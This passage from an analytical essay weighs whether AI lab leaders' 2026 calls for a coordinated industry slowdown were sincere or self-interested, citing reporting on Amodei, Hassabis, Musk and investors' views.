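The idea of pacing removes much of this difficulty. A founder who says only "the race is dangerous" can be told to leave it. If he adds "so let us all slow down together", he can stay. He no longer has to show that his company does little harm in the current race, because he is proposing one in which every company would do less harm. Hassabis had tied his admission in May to a call for government involvement. Employees and former employees had no company to justify, so they had less need of such a remedy. Coxon only urged his former colleagues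 to consider whether they should keep working as before.

A more cynical explanation is that the front-runner went first because it stood to gain. Olson reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown could freeze the leaders' position. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks added that the proposed rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The investor Gavin Baker takes a middle view, which seems more plausible than either extreme. He is sure that Amodei was sincere but also thinks the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term" (quoted by Olson). If both are true, Amodei's interests did not cause his worry but may have made it easier for him to voice it.

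Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei although their companies were behind, which the cynical reading alone does not predict. But a company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and it loses nothing by agreeing until someone asks it to slow down too. Later events fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic and its closest rival, OpenAI, both delayed work on their strongest models, and there is no public record of a similar delay at Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI.

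VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November, when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders proposed detailed limits, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. They say of Musk only that he backed Amodei's direction in September.
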